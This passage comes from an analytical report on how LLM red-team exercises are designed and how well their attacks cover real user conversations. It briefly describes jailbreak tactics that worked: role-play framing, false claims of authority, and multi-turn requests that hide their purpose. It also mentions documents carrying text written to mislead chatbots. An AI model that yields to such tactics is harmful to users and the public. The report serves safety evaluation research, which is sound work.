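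Most of these admissions concern attacks that the exercise missed or misjudged. Ganguli and colleagues did not set out to collect ordinary conversations and did not compare the red-team dialogues with them. Their records show how the exercise's design could have made the two differ, but do not measure the difference.

### Set tasks and points at DEF CON

In August 2023, a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, used a different design. The organisers were SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and AI Village, which runs the convention's AI programme. Their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, so the group included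 people who would not otherwise have attended the convention.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, and that the winners received an expensive graphics card. Anyone attempting every task would have had less than two and a half minutes for each, but in practice people held about eight conversations each. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, they chose their tasks, submitted problematic replies for points and watched their scores on a leaderboard. The organisers rated false geographical information as a task for beginners and inconsistency between languages as one for experts. Because time was limited, participants who wanted points had a reason to choose the easier task and skip the harder one.

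Some tasks led to conversations that an ordinary user could have had. Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural organisation in Tulsa, imagined what a student in Oklahoma might ask about the state's history. One model praised the early Oklahoma politician William H. Murray for supporting Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws. An 11-year-old got detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist. Other participants behaved more like conventional attackers, including one who told a model that it was an actor playing Hitler in a musical and got a love song about the Holocaust.

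The contest's scoring rule was hard to apply. One task was to make a model say that some people were less valuable than others, and a participant got it to say that doctors had more value than people in other professions. CyberScoop reports that the judges disagreed about whether this was a failure. Some thought the model had described the profession's value to society, while Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, thought it had ranked people. Participants in a timed contest are likely to repeat whatever the judges accept, so even one such ruling could influence many later conversations.

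Red-team attacks can resemble everyday use. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report. Their main finding was that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary ways of getting a good answer, such as asking for a story or a role. Claiming authority also worked. One participant told a model that he was a historian with a doctorate, and kept insisting until it agreed that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence".

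The organisers conclude that innocent users might also talk a chatbot into a false answer by accident, because people share their opinions and personal details more freely with a chatbot than with a search engine. This is plausible, since a user who is confidently wrong about a medicine may sound just like a hacker pretending to be. But the organisers inferred this from contestants' conversations, and they would have needed conversations from ordinary users to find out how often it happens.

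Conversation length does not reliably indicate an attack either. The contestants' conversations averaged 9.4 messages, apparently counting both sides, or about 4.7 turns. This is nearly twice WildChat's average but almost the same as the 4.62 turns in ShareChat, the collection of conversations that users chose to share. A contestant might keep going because the model has refused, while a user might keep going because it has been helpful.

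Contestants also found problems they hadn't been asked to look for. At another event, on image generators, a participant was reproducing a demonstration of bias and accidentally got explicit pictures from the prompt "good nurses". AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* treats harm from innocent prompts as the biggest risk of generative AI. To catch such accidents, an exercise has to give participants some freedom to explore.

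### Changing the reward

In 2024, the convention's second contest rewarded a different kind of result. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the first event as broadly accessible prompt hacking and the second as more procedural. *To Err is AI* (2024), a paper on the lessons from the second event, describes how 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They won cash if they showed a panel that the public needed clearer information about what the model was for, what it could do or what its hazards were.

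In 2023, a contestant could score by getting a single bad reply from a model. Under the 2024 rule, a contestant might do better by documenting that a model repeatedly failed at a task its developers had recommended it for. Such a failure could easily come from ordinary use, but the rule did not require that, and contestants could still win by documenting an attack.

Larger prizes can attract far more attacks without widening the range of behaviours tested. In a month-long contest in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, according to Gray Swan (2025), which ran the contest with Britain's AI Security Institute. They succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes. The organisers had specified 44 harmful behaviours in advance, so each attracted an average of about 41,000 attempts. If coverage means the number of kinds of use tested, the contest covered at most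 44, all of them things an AI agent should refuse to do.

Recruitment can widen the range of conversations a red-team exercise produces. In 2026, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran its second multilingual red-team challenge, which focused on the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region. Testers recruited entirely from the United States would struggle to produce the same conversations, however much they were paid.

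### An experiment on instructions

These exercises differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of one design choice by comparing them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to isolate the effect of the instructions. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their designs varied along 13 dimensions. Time limits, for example, ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

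The experiment used instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, run by Anthropic (in 2022), Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of precision, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for steps to make the poison ricin.

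The researchers then gave each set to the same attacker, the small language model GLM-4.7-Flash, and collected 100 attack prompts. A standard program refined the prompts against five openly available models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies out of ten, with six or more counting as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

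| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 150.89 | < 0.001 |
| Precision about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | 26.36 | < 0.001 |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | 11.31 | < 0.001 |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | 4.14 | 0.042 |

The test statistics come from a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression used here to predict whether each attack succeeds. It lets the baseline success rate differ between target models, kinds of harm and original instructions. To test a property, the researchers removed it from the regression and measured how much worse the predictions became. All four properties were statistically significant at the usual threshold.

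Feffer and colleagues also found that, in their experiment, the kind of harm the attacker was told to look for affected its success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm, meaning one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, while a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

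The effect of narrower instructions depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7% as the instructions narrowed further. Against GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, 13.9% of the broadest physical-harm attacks succeeded, compared with 5.3% of the narrowest. A likely reason is that a direct request about ricin triggers a refusal that a vaguer request avoids.

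The results for examples and definitions are weaker than their p-values suggest. The researchers set the kind of harm and the level of precision, but the examples and definitions were already in the original instructions. Comparing attacks with and without examples therefore means comparing a handful of documents that also differ in other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Together, the four properties account for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. The same patterns appeared in a second round with an unnamed frontier model, first as attacker and then as target, but that round can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of other differences between the documents.

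The attacker was also a program, which may respond to instructions differently from a crowdworker paid by the set. Above all, the experiment measured whether attacks succeeded and did not compare them with anything users had written. Instructions that raise the success rate from 14% to 22% might make the attacks either more or less similar to everyday conversations.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision", so finding few harms in an area may reflect the instructions as well as the model. The absence of code attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming is arguably better evidence for this than the regression, because attacks that nobody attempted have no success rate.

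### Reused datasets and near-duplicates

The design of an exercise still matters after the exercise ends, because other researchers reuse the data. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had built or worked with red-team datasets, of whom twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. The researchers also compare four major datasets: Anthropic's 2022 collection, AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench.

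Researchers had practical reasons for reusing data. Some had few datasets to choose from when they started. One picked a dataset that earlier papers had used so that the results could be compared fairly. This makes sense when the goal is to show that a new attack beats an old one. But if every paper tests its attack on the same prompts, a subject missing from those prompts can go untested for years, even as more tests are published.

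Reuse also passes on the original creators' idea of harm. BeaverTails sorts its questions into 14 categories, and a researcher who borrows the questions usually borrows the categories too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the people they interviewed rarely challenged these definitions of harm, though one removed 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

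People who reuse a red-team dataset may narrow it further when they choose which prompts to keep. One participant chose mostly requests for illegal advice and included fewer about fake celebrity news, which he considered less serious. If others make the same choice, the prompts they use will cover fewer subjects than the original dataset.

Even within a subject, the prompts can be repetitive. A participant who used BeaverTails said that it listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were rewordings of one another. Another said that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Near-duplicates can mislead researchers about coverage because they make a dataset larger without adding new kinds of requests.

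Of the 22 people, 19 worked on single-turn prompts, in which the attacker sends one message and judges one reply. About 59% of the conversations in WildChat also had a single turn, but these prompts don't match the form of the other 41%. A single-turn test would miss harmful replies that appear only later in a conversation. One of the three people who studied longer conversations explained that a chatbot may refuse a direct question about making a bomb and still give instructions after several turns in which the user hides the purpose.

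These numbers don't represent the whole field. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The interviewers recruited people who worked on text and left out those who tested images or code. Company red teams may well work differently. Microsoft's, for example, has played distressed users in long conversations. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers end up with narrow data than of how common it is.

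A few participants started closer to real use. One began by asking what an application was for, because an insurer's chatbot and a customer-service agent need different tests. Another collected forum posts about how to "tame" a social chatbot and, after reading them, sorted the users' attempts into six types of risk. This method can reveal attacks that organisers would not have listed. But it depends on users choosing to post about what they did, so it misses problems they don't notice, such as a wrong answer about a rental contract.

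## What text-only testing leaves out

The organisers of a red-team exercise also choose its interface. If it accepts only typed text, participants cannot upload a rental contract, however creative they are or large the prize. Uploads need testing because they add several steps between a user's question and the chatbot's answer, and any of those steps can go wrong.

### From upload to answer

Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot his twelve-page, 6,000-word contract and asks, "How much notice do I have to give?" He wrote only eight words of the conversation, about one in 750. The landlord's lawyer wrote the rest, and the tenant may never have read it.

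A chatbot may receive only parts of an uploaded PDF. *IntraGuard* (2026), a paper about academics who get chatbots to write their peer reviews, describes a common method. Software extracts the text and cuts it into pieces. A search program then picks the pieces most relevant to the user's question, and the model receives them with the question as a single prompt. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a rental contract requires. Page two might mention one month's notice, while page nine extends it to two months under the heading "Termination". If the search picks page two and misses page nine, the model could reasonably answer one month, and a tenant who relied on that answer would owe another month's rent.

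*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a chatbot platform at a Japanese university hospital. Its developers rejected giving the model only part of a document, because the model may then answer as if it had read all of it. Their software gives the model the full text if it fits. Otherwise, it provides none of the text, and the model must use other software to split the file or extract what it needs. The software finds no text in scanned pages, so the model reads them as images. For forms, the developers instruct the model to distinguish handwriting from print and not to replace an unclear number or date with a plausible one.

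When a user attaches a file, the typed message can be very short because the file carries much of the meaning. A user might send "Is this normal?" with a lease, a blood test or a photograph of a rash. A safety filter that checked only the typed message would have almost no information about the request.

Files also bring in private information. The contract contains the tenant's address and perhaps the landlord's bank details, which the landlord never agreed to share with a chatbot. Typed conversations contain such data too. Most of the 300 people who donated their chat histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* had disclosed personal data by mid-2025. But a user who uploads a contract shares everything in it instead of choosing which details to type.

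A file may contain text that its author wrote to mislead the chatbot, so a conversation can include an attack even when the user's purpose is ordinary. Red-teamers who write every word themselves are unlikely to produce such a conversation.

### Failures that typing can't reveal

A tester who can't upload files can paste the contract into the message box instead. This checks whether the model can find a clause in a long text, but it bypasses the software that prepares uploaded files. The table shows which failures each method could reveal.

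| Failure | Typed question | Pasted text | Uploaded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks a clause in a long text | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model's summary drops an exception | No | Yes | Yes |
| The search leaves out the relevant page | No | Usually not | Yes |
| The software garbles a table or loses a scanned page | No | No | Yes |

The tenant's wrong answer could have come from any of the four. A developer who pasted the contract into the chatbot and got the right answer might conclude that it reads contracts well, and miss that the search caused the error.

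Researchers could measure the effect of uploading a file by giving a chatbot the same contract and question twice, once as typed text and once as a file, and comparing the error rates. No published study appears to have done this, so uploading might make errors slightly more likely or many times more likely.

Testers can also miss documents that a chatbot's builder has attached. In *EduWild*, 70% of the chatbots that educators built had at least one reference file, such as a syllabus or a textbook, as did 91% of those that went into use. A student who only typed could still get an answer that depended on one of these files. A red team could find any failures these files caused by typing, but only if it tested the finished chatbots instead of the underlying models.

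### Images

Researchers know more about how image uploads change what people ask for. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations from August and September 2024 in which the user uploaded an image. It compared these with an equal number of text-only conversations and repeated the analyses on ChatGPT data that included 23,413 conversations with images.

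A language model first summarised each user's task in 50 words or fewer. The researchers turned the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and looked for tasks in one group that lay unusually far from those in the other. By this measure, 76% of the image tasks fell outside the range of the text-only tasks, while 43% of the text-only tasks fell outside the range of the image tasks. A second method gave at most 30% and less than 1% respectively for the same two figures. The estimates depend heavily on the method, but the image tasks ranged more widely by both.

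Two people also checked 200 of the image conversations, because a distant embedding doesn't prove that a task needs an image. On average, they judged that 30% could not reasonably have taken place in text alone. People often upload a screenshot of code or a spreadsheet to avoid retyping it. A typed test might cover the same task without checking whether the chatbot reads the screenshot correctly.

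Testers who can upload images may still choose unrepresentative ones. Ye and colleagues compared the Copilot conversations with 866 tasks from published benchmarks. Tasks that combined recognising something with reasoning about it, such as counting objects, were about three times as common in the benchmarks as in real use. Tasks that combined recognition with writing code made up 3.9% of real conversations but were less than a tenth as common in the benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly measure ability rather than safety, but a red team that uploaded only offensive pictures would have a similar problem, since it would never try a photographed contract.

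### Voice, memory and tools

Text-only tests cannot produce speech recognition errors. For example, a carer who asks aloud about fifteen milligrams of a painkiller may get an answer about fifty.

Some chatbots store details from one conversation for use in later ones. In the donated histories behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stored such details for 65 of 80 people, across 1,058 conversations. If a chatbot has stored that a tenant lives in Germany, it may keep applying German law after he moves to Austria. A tester who opens a new account for every attack would never see this kind of error.

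A chatbot connected to a tool can act on its mistakes. For example, if it gets a tenant's notice period wrong, it might email the landlord to give one month's notice before the tenant can check his contract. A text-only test could reveal the wrong answer, but not whether the chatbot would ask for confirmation before sending the email.

### Exercises limited to text

No known published red-team exercise expressly banned uploads. In the documented cases, the interface or the choice of models prevented them.

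The clearest example of text-only testing is a pilot that NIST planned for autumn 2024. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) asked developers to submit applications for three invented scenarios: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and giving travel advice. Each application had to be "a textual dialogue system". The common interface exchanged only strings of text with the application, so testers could not attach files.

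Pasting the tenant's contract would not have been a dependable substitute for uploading it, because applications only had to accept messages of up to 512 characters, roughly 90 words, and the contract would be about 70 times as long. Schwartz and colleagues call this minimum arbitrary and say they wanted to reflect regular use rather than specialists' elaborate prompts. That is sensible for typed messages, but uploading a contract is also regular use, and it produces a far longer input than most specialists would type.

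The plan also ruled out memory between sessions and the use of personal data. NIST wanted to balance realism against experimental control, so it used substitutes, such as asking for information about fictional characters instead of real people. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that tracking users over time is important for future evaluations. Their reasons for these limits are good, and a single text interface presumably made it easier to record every session in the same way. But the field testers, who stood in for ordinary users, had the same interface as the red-teamers, so comparing the two groups can't reveal failures that neither could trigger.

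The public contest at DEF CON in 2023 had a similar limit. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), an article in *Foreign Policy*, reports that the contest covered only text models, and adds that photos, audio and video create further opportunities for harm. In an account by one participant, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that bringing in thousands of people with different experiences and ways of speaking better reflects how the public will use chatbots. This is probably true of how people word their prompts, but a text-only contest can't test the photographs that many real users will want to send.

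Some automated tools have the same restriction. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, a program that customers can use to attack their own AI applications, supports only single-turn text interactions, according to its documentation. By default, it uses ten prompts for each of four subjects: violence, hate and unfairness, sexual content, and self-harm. A law firm that had built a chatbot to read contracts could run all 40 prompts and get a clean result without testing the chatbot on a contract.

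### Singapore's 2026 challenge

Singapore's second red-team challenge gave participants much more to test than a text box. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries came to Singapore in January 2026 and spent three hours testing seven simulated applications, each in English and again in a language of their region.

Two of the seven were plain chatbots with a secret to protect. The others worked with more than typed conversation:

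- a shopping assistant that could make purchases
- a programming assistant that wrote and ran code
- a research assistant that fetched and summarised web pages from addresses the user supplied
- an assistant with access to a file system
- an invoice processor that read images

Participants presumably uploaded images to the invoice processor, although IMDA describes how it handled the images and not how they arrived.

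The range of purposes was much narrower. The challenge was about data leaks, and participants scored by finding a hidden string of text in each application, with more points for finding it faster. Someone who noticed that the invoice processor had added up an honest invoice wrongly would have lost time and earned no points. The challenge therefore covers deliberate attacks through several modes but very little ordinary use of them, so the tenant's problem could have gone unnoticed even here.

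The results also can't show how much the extra modes mattered. IMDA gives success rates by language and by type of attack. Three of the four types succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English, but these averages combine the image processor with the plain chatbots.

### How often people attach files

A red team could reasonably leave document uploads until later if they were rare, but published figures don't establish how common they are. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia accounts for 7.8% of messages on individual ChatGPT accounts, and for more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. But the category covers making, analysing and finding media, and its share has grown since OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. It includes typed requests for a picture of a castle, for example, even when nothing is attached. The tenant did attach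 a contract, but his question might be counted under practical guidance instead.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks messages down by topic and by whether people want information or a finished piece of work, but doesn't give the share that include attachments. OpenAI warns that these data probably under-represent business and technical use. Attachments may well be more common in offices, where much of the work involves documents. Ye and colleagues selected conversations that contained an image, so their work can't show how common attachments are either. They note that researchers still lack evidence on how often people use such features.

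For many purposes, the share of messages with a file attached is the wrong measure, because a whole conversation can depend on one upload. If 15 of 100 conversations began with an upload and each contained ten user messages, only 1.5% of the messages would have a file attached, but 15% of the conversations would depend on one.

### A bound for the untested share

Even without a reliable figure, a developer can work out how much text-only testing leaves open. Let w be the share of conversations that use documents, h_text the failure rate in the other conversations, and h_document the failure rate in those with documents. The total failure rate is:

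(1 − w)·h_text + w·h_document

Suppose 15% of conversations include documents (an invented figure) and the rest are text only. Suppose also, generously, that users' text conversations fail at most 0.57% of the time, the upper bound from 520 tests with no failures. Text conversations then add at most 0.85 × 0.57%, or 0.48 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. Nobody has tested conversations with documents, so their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and they could add up to 15 points. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 15.5%.

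This shows how much the text tests leave unknown. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, since hardly anyone would expect a chatbot to fail with every document it receives. If it failed with one in 100, the total failure rate would be at most 0.63%. But the text tests would give the same result in either case, so a developer who reports 0.57% for the whole product is assuming that documents are no riskier than typed text.

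More text testing would barely lower the ceiling, which would still be just over 15% after 10,000 clean tests. But 59 clean tests with documents, such as contracts, medical letters and bank statements, would put h_document below about 5% and bring the ceiling down to about 1.2%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined ceiling has up to a 10% chance of being wrong.

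Those 59 documents would have to be typical of what users upload. If they were all neatly typed PDFs, the test would not cover scans and photographs, and the developer would have to repeat the calculation for those with a new w. The same applies to voice, memory and tools.

### Logs with the same gap

Drawing tests from real conversations would not always fix this, because the logs often lack the files too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required donors to share their conversations, for $5, and let them choose whether to add uploaded PDFs and images for another $3. Researchers may therefore have a donor's question about a contract without the contract, and no way to check the answer.

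ShareChat keeps more than plain text, but the extras that Yan and colleagues describe, such as source links and visible reasoning, come from the chatbot. To study the tenant's problem, researchers would also need what he gave the chatbot.

Even a company with access to its own traffic may leave attachments out of its tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply, so that OpenAI could estimate how the model would behave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In their main experiments, they excluded every conversation with a file attachment because of "technical limitations" in their software. They also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, and traffic from Codex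 (OpenAI's programming tool) and from outside software that uses OpenAI's models.

Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. The size of the sample makes those estimates more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about attachments, where the bound above still applies with the true value of w.

A gap is also hard to spot when the attacks and the usage data share it. If a researcher compares typed attacks with a log of only typed messages, neither includes documents. The measured overlap would be the same whether documents made up 1% of real traffic or half of it.

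## Measuring overlap between attack prompts and user logs

An analyst who wants to know how far a set of attacks overlaps with a log of real conversations can follow seven steps:

1. Choose what to count. Prompts, meaning single messages, suit lists of one-line attacks but leave out whatever came next. Conversations include the follow-up messages. Counting users stops one person with hundreds of similar chats from dominating the result, although public logs identify users only roughly.
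2. Draw a random sample from each collection, and leave the hostile conversations in the log. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* dropped them from WildChat to study everyday failures, but in this comparison they are the conversations that attacks are most likely to match.
3. Remove duplicates, but record how many copies each text had. A jailbreak that 1,000 people pasted is only one kind of attack, yet it accounts for 1,000 conversations.
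4. Match the language and the period. Otherwise an English attack may look unusual merely because much of the log is in Russian or Chinese.
5. Turn each text into numbers, usually an embedding. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared people with simulated users, embedded only the users' messages so that the models' wording would not affect the distances.
6. Calculate how close the two sets of numbers are.
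7. Read some of the matches, and also some of the conversations without one. If 940 conversations have no match, one mistake in a sample of 100 suggests about nine in all.

### Nearest neighbours in each direction

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 logged conversations and 200 attacks. She embeds the users' messages and measures the cosine distance between each conversation and each attack. This distance is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. She treats a pair as close if the distance is 0.3 or less.

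Sixty of the logged conversations are close to at least one attack, so the attacks cover 6% of use. The red team tried nothing close to the other 94%. Of the attacks, 150, or 75%, are close to a logged conversation. The two percentages can differ this much because many attacks may be close to the same conversation, as when 40 variants of a question about painkillers all match one carer's question.

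The developer chose the threshold of 0.3, and other choices would give very different results:

| Largest distance that counts as close | Logged conversations with a close attack | Attacks with a close logged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 (1.8%) | 50 (25%) |
| 0.3 | 60 (6%) | 150 (75%) |
| 0.4 | 220 (22%) | 190 (95%) |

To choose a distance threshold, a researcher could ask two people to read attack prompts paired with user conversations at various distances and judge whether a failure in one would suggest a failure in the other. She should do this before calculating coverage, because she may otherwise be tempted to pick the threshold that gives the highest coverage.

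Both percentages also depend on sample size. If she sampled 10,000 logged conversations instead of 1,000, more of the attacks would probably be close to one, and the 75% would rise although the attacks hadn't changed. The 6% would stay about the same, but it would rise if she added attacks.

Suppose 200 attack prompts cover 6% of 1,000 varied conversations from a user log. Even 200 real conversations from the same log would not cover all 1,000, so a researcher can judge the 6% by drawing another 200 and measuring their coverage. If they cover 30%, the attacks' coverage is poor. If they cover 8%, the attacks cover almost as much as real conversations would, and the low figure mostly reflects how varied the log is.

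Coverage also changes if the developer counts clusters instead of conversations. Suppose the developer sorts the log into 50 clusters and finds the 60 matched conversations in 12 of them. If one match is enough to cover a cluster, coverage is 24%. If at least half of a cluster's conversations must have a match for it to count as covered, perhaps only two clusters qualify, and coverage is 4%. The attacks may also fall into groups, such as 20 families of variants. If the 150 matched attacks all come from five of those families, only 25% of the families have a match in the log.

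A single threshold also has the drawback of treating crowded and sparse regions alike. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes a measure, also called coverage, that gives each real item its own radius, equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real items, where k might be five. A generated item covers the real one if it falls within that radius. If the real items are user prompts and the generated items are attacks, an attack would have to come very close to a routine question about Python, because thousands of similar questions surround it, but could match an unusual question from further away. Earlier measures of how well generated items cover real ones drew the radius around the generated items, so one odd item could seem to cover a large region.

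### Measures that give one number

Other measures reduce the comparison to a single figure. A second invented case shows how these measures differ. In this case, a log is spread evenly over 20 topics, and a red team covers only one of them but writes its attacks just as users write about that topic. Two conversations have an average similarity of 0.20 if they share a topic and 0.05 if they don't.

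Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the similarity within each collection with the similarity between them. Its square is:

MMD² = (average similarity within the attacks) + (average similarity within the log) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

Two attacks have an average similarity of 0.20. Two conversations from the log share a topic only one time in 20. Similarity is 0.20 for pairs that share a topic and 0.05 for pairs that don't, so the log's average is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. An attack and a logged conversation also share a topic one time in 20, so the average between the collections is 0.0575. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the averages within each collection minus twice the average between them, or 0.20 + 0.0575 − 0.115 = 0.1425. It would be 0 if the collections had the same distribution.

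Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the items in one collection would have to move to match the other. It is easy to calculate for a single quantity. If three logged conversations have 1, 2 and 3 turns and three attacks have 3, 4 and 8, pairing them in order gives gaps of 2, 2 and 5 turns, and a distance of 3. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) used it this way to compare the lengths of real and simulated dialogues. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so analysts often use the sliced Wasserstein distance instead. They project the embeddings onto many random lines, calculate the distance along each line and take the average.

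A third approach is to train a classifier to tell the collections apart, as in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). If it does better than chance on texts that weren't used in training, the collections differ. The analyst has to hold back some texts for this check, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small data sets. Accuracy can also be misleading when the samples differ in size. With 1,000 logged conversations and 200 attacks, a classifier that always answered "log" would be right 83% of the time.

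The table shows the value of each measure for the 20-topic log. Conversations on the same topic count as close, and for the Wasserstein distance, any two different topics are assumed to be one unit apart.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks with a close logged conversation | 100% |
| Logged conversations with a close attack | 5% |
| Squared MMD | 0.14 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.95 |
| Best classifier, equal samples | 97.5% correct |

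The last three measures are high, which correctly shows that the collections differ. But they would also be high if the red team had written about something no user had mentioned, so an analyst can't tell from them that every attack has a counterpart in the log. An analyst who reports one of these measures should also report nearest neighbours in both directions.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the classifier's odds also give the ratio between the two distributions, up to a known constant. This ratio is the weight P/Q used to reweight test results. If a classifier trained on equal samples gives an attack a 20% chance of coming from the log, the attack's weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

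Classifiers can also succeed by picking up on superficial differences such as length. If attacks are usually longer than ordinary messages, a program could separate them by counting words. *DialFork* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the distance between sets of dialogues, controls for this by checking whether the difference in average length alone would put the sets in the same order as its proposed measure.

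### Comparing behaviour instead of wording

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, carried out most of these steps on WildChat to test whether language models simulating users behave like real users. They extracted each user's goal from 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a chatbot.

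They did not embed the conversations directly. A language model first described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The researchers embedded these descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters. If P(c) is the share of real users' conversations in cluster c and Q(c) is the simulator's share, they calculated:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log(P(c)/Q(c))

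The Kullback–Leibler divergence from real conversations (P) to simulated ones (Q) is high when real users often do things that the simulator rarely does. Swapping P and Q measures the reverse, how often the simulator does things that users rarely do. The first divergence is infinite if any cluster contains real conversations but no simulated ones, so Mehri and colleagues smoothed the counts. A red team that could not upload images would have no attacks in the clusters where users did, and its score would depend partly on how much smoothing the analyst applied.

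The researchers also combined the two directions in a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As a baseline, they matched each real conversation with another real one that had a similar goal but came from a different user. The divergence between these two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulators scored 0.246 and 0.411, so ordinary variation between users could not explain the gap between simulated and real users. A classifier could tell the two apart 91% to 99.6% of the time.

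When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead, the gap nearly disappeared. The simulated users had the same goals as the real ones, so they used much of the same vocabulary, and the embeddings mostly reflected this shared content. For example, one of the best simulators was far too friendly in coding conversations, adding greetings and thanks that real users left out, but this difference could fail to show up at all in an embedding of the subject alone.

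To check the clusters, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. Changing the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000 hardly affected the ranking of the simulators. These results make the method a good model for comparing red-teamers with users. However, they did not study attackers, and the method's descriptions would need an extra category for intent.

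### AdvBench, HarmBench and Kaur's comparison

Researchers have often used AdvBench and HarmBench as stand-ins for attacks. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) explains that AdvBench's creators wanted attackers to find a single string that would make a model comply with as many of the benchmark's 520 harmful instructions as possible. AdvBench therefore lists harmful requests without the wording an attacker might use to disguise them.

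HarmBench has 400 requests, grouped into seven categories by meaning and four by function, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026). The requests are direct and short, averaging about 18 tokens (words or parts of words) according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). The attacks in WildJailbreak average about 142 tokens. Language models produced them by rewriting direct requests using tactics from real jailbreaks.

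AdvBench and HarmBench are both repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared each with an equally large sample of school maths problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with just over 6% of the maths problems. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts still had one. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with near-duplicates for 16% of its prompts at 0.85, but that was still over four times the rate for its maths sample.

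Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, also found that the benchmarks overuse phrases such as "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled criminals rarely write this way. That is plausible, but they compared the benchmarks' wording with that of maths problems, not real attacks, so their analysis cannot show how often attackers use such phrases.

Kaur compared both benchmarks with 9,089 first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using TF-IDF and a small neural embedding model. TF-IDF counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. The average similarity within the benchmarks was 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with the embedding model. Between the benchmarks and the real messages, it was 0.057 and 0.055. Benchmark prompts were thus 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real messages.

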